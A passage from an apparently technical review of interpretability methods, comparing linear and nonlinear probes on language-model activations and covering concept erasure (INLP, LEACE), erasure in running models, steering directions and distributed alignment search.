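| United States | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

They call the MLP's improvement minimal and take this as strong evidence that the models represent place linearly, or at least that place is linearly decodable.

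Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *More than Correlation*, where they probed two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, for the coordinates of cities. More complex probes consistently beat linear ones, especially on GPT-Neo, although the gains nearly stopped after three layers.

The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. On places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP also did better than the linear probe at every model size. Its gain of 0.015 to 0.020, on top of an R² of 0.9, removed 13% to 19% of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained. In New York, the MLP did worse at every size. This must be a problem with training or overfitting, since 4 of its 256 hidden units would be enough to copy a linear probe with two outputs.

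The experiments also differed in ways that could affect the gap. Chen and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of a prompt that asked for the city's coordinates. They searched over the depth and width of the nonlinear probe, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark used a single size. Chen and colleagues also trained probes to minimise the distance on the globe between the predicted and true locations, as well as the usual squared error in degrees.

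Squared error is an awkward choice for longitude. As Chen and colleagues point out, 180° east and 180° west are the same meridian, but squared error treats them as 360° apart. A degree of longitude also covers less ground near the poles, which squared error doesn't account for.

The choice of coordinates also affects the gap. Suppose a network stores each place as a point (x, y, z) on a globe of radius 1, with one direction for each coordinate. If the target is x, y and z, a linear probe can predict it perfectly, so an MLP can't do better. But latitude, which is arcsin(z), and longitude, which is the angle of the point (x, y) around the axis, are nonlinear functions of the stored coordinates. For places spread evenly over the globe, the best linear probe would have an R² of 0.99 for latitude but only 9/16, or about 0.56, for longitude. An MLP could get close to 1 on both. There would be a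 large gap for longitude even though the network stores location linearly.

Changing the loss can also change how well the linear probe trains. Ridge regression has an exact solution. When the loss was distance on the globe, Chen and colleagues had to train the linear probe by stochastic gradient descent, which may stop short of the best weights. Some of the nonlinear probes' advantage could therefore come from poor training of the linear probe. To find out whether the smaller models represent location less linearly than Llama-2, someone would have to probe all of them with the same tokens, target and loss.

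### When both probes read a correlate

Even a perfect tie may concern a different property from the one in the label. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a model could have a feature for each country without having a map. A linear probe could then predict latitude as

latitude = Σₖ (average latitude of country k) × (1 if the place is in country k, otherwise 0)

This places everything at the centre of its country. If the activations contain nothing else about location, no other function can do better on average, so an MLP would only match the linear probe, even with unlimited data. The same would be true for any label that depends only on the country, such as the number of letters in its name.

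Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that country accounts for most of what the probes can predict. Giving each place the average coordinates of its true country yields an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for a linear probe on Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country could linearly predict, the probe's R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe trained on what was left could still partly order places within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

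Country features could also explain the MLP's small gain on world places. If the activations leave some doubt about the country, the best prediction averages the possible countries' locations, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities are usually nonlinear functions of the activations, as in softmax. An MLP could therefore beat a linear probe by estimating the country probabilities better, even if the model contains no nonlinear map.

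Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of training. For Llama-2-70B, the average proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, while random guessing would give 0.5. A place's proximity error is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Gurnee and Tegmark regard the result as weak evidence for a real spatial representation, since features for larger regions could also produce it. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every probe then did worse than always predicting the average location of the missing continent.

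Some correlates are available without a language model. Barenholtz also trained probes on static word vectors, which are based on the words that appear near each word in a large body of text and are the same in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79. The words that occur near a place's name in text may therefore be enough to predict much of its location.

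Garg proposes measuring how much simple features of the input already predict, and calls this score the floor. The best score that the full input allows is the ceiling. A probe's score R can then be restated as

(R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

which is the share of the available room above the floor that the probe recovers. Short letter sequences from the place names gave floors of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York City. With a ceiling of 1, the linear probe on Llama-2-70B recovers 77% of the room for the world, but only 4% for New York. On Llama-2-7B, both the linear and the MLP probe score below the New York floor. Their near-tie there is no evidence of a linear map of the city, because spelling alone predicts location better than either probe.

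The gap can also vanish because the label is so easy to predict from the text alone that nonlinear probes have no room to do better. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations have reached accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg found that a classifier using only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, so linear and nonlinear probes could both succeed by picking up the same cues. On two datasets of statements that compare numbers, text features alone predicted whether a statement was true with 97% to 99% accuracy.

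The Othello result passes this test. Garg computed a floor accuracy from who placed each disc and when, ignoring later captures. For the relative label, the floor was 81%, well below the linear probe's 98.6%, so that probe must also be picking up the effect of captures. For colour, the floor was 80%, above the linear probe's 74.5%.

When researchers suspect a particular correlate, they can compare the probes on the part of the label it doesn't explain. For places, they could subtract the country's average coordinates from each label, so that knowing the country no longer helps, and train both probes on the remainder. If the probes tied with scores well above zero, that would be evidence about position within countries. A tie near zero would suggest that the original probes had mostly relied on information about the country.

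## Erasing and intervening on linear directions

Subtracting a known correlate from the labels can show what two tied probes have in common. Researchers can also subtract linear directions from the activations to test whether the network encodes the property nonlinearly as well, which probe scores alone cannot show. If a network encodes a property both linearly and nonlinearly, the linear probe reads the linear form and the MLP gains nothing from the nonlinear one, so the two probes tie even with unlimited data and perfect training.

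Researchers look for the second form by removing everything a linear probe can use and then training a new nonlinear probe on what remains. If this probe still predicts the property, the original activations held nonlinear information about it. The removal should be linear (multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a constant), because a nonlinear edit could turn linear information into a nonlinear pattern.

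### Two ways to erase a property

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP. It works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from every activation vector. If its weights w have length 1, this replaces h with h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier beats chance.

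One round of INLP is seldom enough, because several directions can each encode part of the property, but every round may also remove other information. For gender in word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the class means worked about as well as many rounds of INLP.

*LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, and proves why the class means matter. Linear predictors can do no better than a constant one exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are enough for the following reason:

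1. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of that class's mean activation.
2. For a convex loss, such as log loss or squared error, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score.
3. If all classes have the same mean, they have the same average score, so the predictor does no better than a constant equal to that score.

Equal class means are also necessary because, as with the XOR label, the slope of the log loss at the best constant prediction is proportional to the differences between those means.

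Many linear edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. With two classes, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class means, Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations and μ their overall mean. LEACE therefore moves each vector along δ, by an amount that it reads with the weights Σ⁻¹δ. For a two-class property it removes only one dimension, however many directions carry the property.

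The guarantee covers convex losses but not every score that researchers report. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when both classes have the same mean. Suppose every member of class A scores 0, while a third of class B score 2 and the rest score −1. Both classes average 0, but B scores lower than A in two thirds of pairs, so predicting B from low scores gives an AUROC of 2/3. A linear AUROC slightly above 0.5 after LEACE therefore doesn't mean that the erasure failed.

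### LEACE in two dimensions

Suppose a network writes a property s, which is 1 or −1, along the direction (1, 0), and a feature t that looks unrelated to s along (1, 1). The value of t is 2 or −2 when s is 1, and 1 or −1 when s is −1. The four cases are equally common.

| s | Activations (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1 | (−1, −2) | 1 | (−2, −2) |
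| −1 | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1) |

A linear probe with weights (1, −1) classifies every case correctly, so an MLP can at best match its accuracy. But s can also be determined from the size of t, and no linear probe can use that relationship.

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). The covariance matrix has the rows (3.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.5), which gives Σ⁻¹δ = (2, −2) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 4. Therefore

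r(h) = h − (2, 0) · (2x₁ − 2x₂)/4 = (x₂, x₂)

Before the erasure, both probes were 100% accurate. Both class means are now at the origin, so logistic regression drops to chance accuracy, 50%. An MLP is still 100% accurate because it can use each point's distance from the origin.

INLP would not have revealed the second form. Its first round removes the direction (1, −1), which leaves the class means at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). These still differ, so a second round removes (1, 1), and every point ends up at the origin. The MLP would then perform at chance, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that there was no second form. LEACE is therefore the better eraser for this test.

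LEACE can also delete nonlinear structure that lies along the direction it removes. In the earlier example of uncomfortable temperatures, the class means differ (0.55 and 0.45), so LEACE would erase the only activation, along with its nonlinear pattern.

### What nonlinear probes recover

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on GloVe word vectors labeled by whether each word leans male or female. Before erasure, linear and kernel classifiers were all more than 99% accurate. After linear erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 97% and a polynomial kernel classifier 98%. The vectors therefore contained a great deal of nonlinear information about gender that the similar accuracies before erasure had not revealed.

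They then tried to erase gender in the feature spaces of nonlinear kernels. The score of a classifier with the same kernel and settings fell to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But the MLP still scored 97% whichever kernel they used for the erasure, and a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98%.

They turned the erased features back into word vectors by training a neural network to imitate the erasure, even for the linear kernel. This complicates the result, because the network is nonlinear and could have preserved some linear information in a nonlinear form. LEACE does not require this step.

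In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three properties, each with 7,200 training examples, and then trained a new MLP with 128 hidden units. They also tried a second linear step that removes the two directions along which the classes' covariances differ most. The table shows the MLP's accuracy, averaged over the models.

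| Property | Always guessing the most common class | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender in biographies | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety of responses | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

After LEACE, the MLP was on average 18.6 points more accurate than guessing. For sycophancy, nearly all the remaining signal was a difference in covariance, as in the two-dimensional example. For gender and safety, much of it was more complicated.

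In five of the 39 combinations of model and property, the MLP's accuracy equalled, to three decimal places, what guessing would give, which suggests that it gave every example the same label. This can be a failure of the probe, as with gender in Gemma-3-12B, where the MLP scored 53.9% after LEACE but 60.6% after the covariance step, which removes more. Removing dimensions can't add information, so the first MLP had missed something that was there.

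Researchers have found the same difficulty with nonlinear erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a case where MLP probes fell to chance after erasure while a support vector machine with an RBF kernel was still about 80% accurate. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, new MLPs did about as well as the kernel method.

Stronger erasers can bring several kinds of probe close to guessing. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), an MLP, an RBF-kernel method and a nearest-neighbour classifier all scored within 0.6 to 3.1 points of guessing on gender in biographies. On another dataset, they scored 2.8 to 7.2 points above guessing, with the MLP lowest. Such erasure can require discarding many dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a property became steadily harder to recover as the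 eraser kept fewer dimensions. A researcher who relies on a probe's failure to recover a property should at least add a known nonlinear pattern to the erased activations and check that the probe finds it.

A nonlinear probe can also recover an erased label when every feature is linear. Suppose a model marks requests about hacking by adding (1, 0) to its activations and requests about poisons by adding (0, 1), while harmless requests add nothing. If the label is "harmful", and the two harmful kinds are equally common, LEACE removes the direction (1, 1). Harmless requests then lie midway between the two harmful kinds. An MLP can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, although the model used only one direction for each harmful kind. The recovery shows that one direction doesn't capture the label, but not that the network computes a separate nonlinear code for it.

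### Erasing a property from a running model

Erasure can also help show whether a network uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the property from a model's activations, running the rest of the model and measuring how much its predictions change. It used INLP on BERT and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the information to predict words.

However, the result depends on the erasure method. To remove part-of-speech information, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE deleted only 17. Even after INLP, a linear classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The damage to BERT's word predictions was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, even though linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers.

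If predictions do not change after erasure, the model may still use the property, because it could hold a nonlinear copy and make it linearly readable again in the next block. In the two-dimensional example, two ReLU units could compute the absolute value of x₂ and restore s. *LEACE* therefore also tests erasure at every layer in turn. For LLaMA-7B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. Another linear eraser, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it damaged more unrelated information.

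Many studies use a simpler intervention that removes only the probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can't establish whether a model needs a property. Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first activation. Removing that activation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover the label from the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first activation and doesn't change if it uses the second. The label is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without it.

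Jiang trained small transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models on three tasks: tracking whether a bit string has an even or odd number of 1s (parity), combining permutations, and tracking the depth of nested brackets. In 58 of 60 trained models, after Jiang removed the direction the first probe had found, a new probe came within 0.02 of the first probe's accuracy. On the bracket task, removing that direction lowered a transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third, although the new probe was as accurate as the old one.

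Jiang used INLP to remove many directions from models trained on parity and permutations. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the models lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Removing only one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which on its own might suggest that the models don't use the property.

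This is much better evidence that the models depend on the erased subspaces, but those subspaces may contain more than the property. Parity has only two classes, so LEACE would remove one dimension, while INLP removed an average of 66 to 100 of the 128. Random subspaces control for the number of dimensions, but they are less likely than the erased ones to contain other things the model needs.

By contrast, one Mamba model still solved the parity task after INLP removed 23 directions, even though a new linear probe scored only 51.4% on parity. The erasure was at the model's last layer, where an ordinary linear output head would compute parity from the activations with little more than a weighted sum. If the model has such a head, it was probably still using a linear signal that the new probe missed, rather than a nonlinear copy of parity.

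Linear erasure was also incomplete in larger, pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters. It reduced probe performance to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before reaching Jiang's limit of 256 directions.

### Directions for probing and directions for steering

Researchers can also add a direction to the activations to push the model's output towards a property, which is called steering. The probe's weight vector may not be the best direction for steering, because adding it can also change other features, as in the earlier example of cats and happiness.

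Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where Σ is now the covariance within the classes. The family runs from LDA-like directions at small λ to the mean difference δ at very large λ, both familiar from the mean-shift study of hallucination. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

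The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. Probing worked best when λ was about one to three times the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In all six cases, steering worked best at larger values of λ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

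For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. The in-between direction's advantage is less certain than the main result, because it shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

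A linear probe can be highly accurate even if steering along its weights has little effect on what the model does. The property may still be linearly encoded along a different direction, so researchers should try steering along the mean difference before they conclude that it isn't.

### When an intervention can fit anything

Interventions don't have to be linear. One method, distributed alignment search, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by swapping one of the algorithm's variables between two inputs:

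1. Choose an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, and apply it to the activations for both inputs.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from one result into the other.
3. Apply the inverse of φ, put the new activations back into the network and let it finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers train φ to make the outputs match as often as possible, usually restricting it to rotations or similar linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, almost any network can match almost any algorithm perfectly. They assume that:

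- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are,
- different inputs always produce different activations,
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output,
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables, and
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify both inputs, so a flexible enough φ can compute the answer the algorithm would give and set the activations so that the network produces it. This resembles the earlier argument that a perfect probe could extract a label from any network that keeps its inputs distinct. The dispute about probe capacity therefore also applies to the alignment map.

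Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the answer. With a nonlinear map, models with random weights matched this algorithm almost perfectly, although they could not do the task. With a linear map, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match, and the match improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

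That pattern makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task. When they tested the nonlinear map on names absent from its training data, it failed. They prove only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find one that works on new inputs. Held-out conditions and untrained networks are therefore as useful for checking interventions as for checking probes.

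The danger is smaller when researchers don't train the map on the outputs it is supposed to explain. In the Othello experiments, the MLP probes were trained only to predict the board, yet edits based on them changed the network's moves as expected.

### Reading a tie together with the erasure test

The table combines the original probe comparison with the result of retraining a nonlinear probe after linear erasure. It covers what information the activations contain, but not whether the network uses that information.

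| Before erasure | Nonlinear probe recovers the property afterwards | Nonlinear probe stays at chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The activations also carry nonlinear information about the property, which the tie had hidden. This may be a separate code, or a by-product of several linear features that share one label. | There is no sign of a second form outside the erased directions. This supports a purely linear account if the probe can find planted patterns in the erased activations. |
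| Gap | Nonlinear information probably explains at least part of the gap. | A badly fitted linear probe may have caused the gap, the nonlinear pattern may have lain along the erased directions, or the new probe may have failed to train. |
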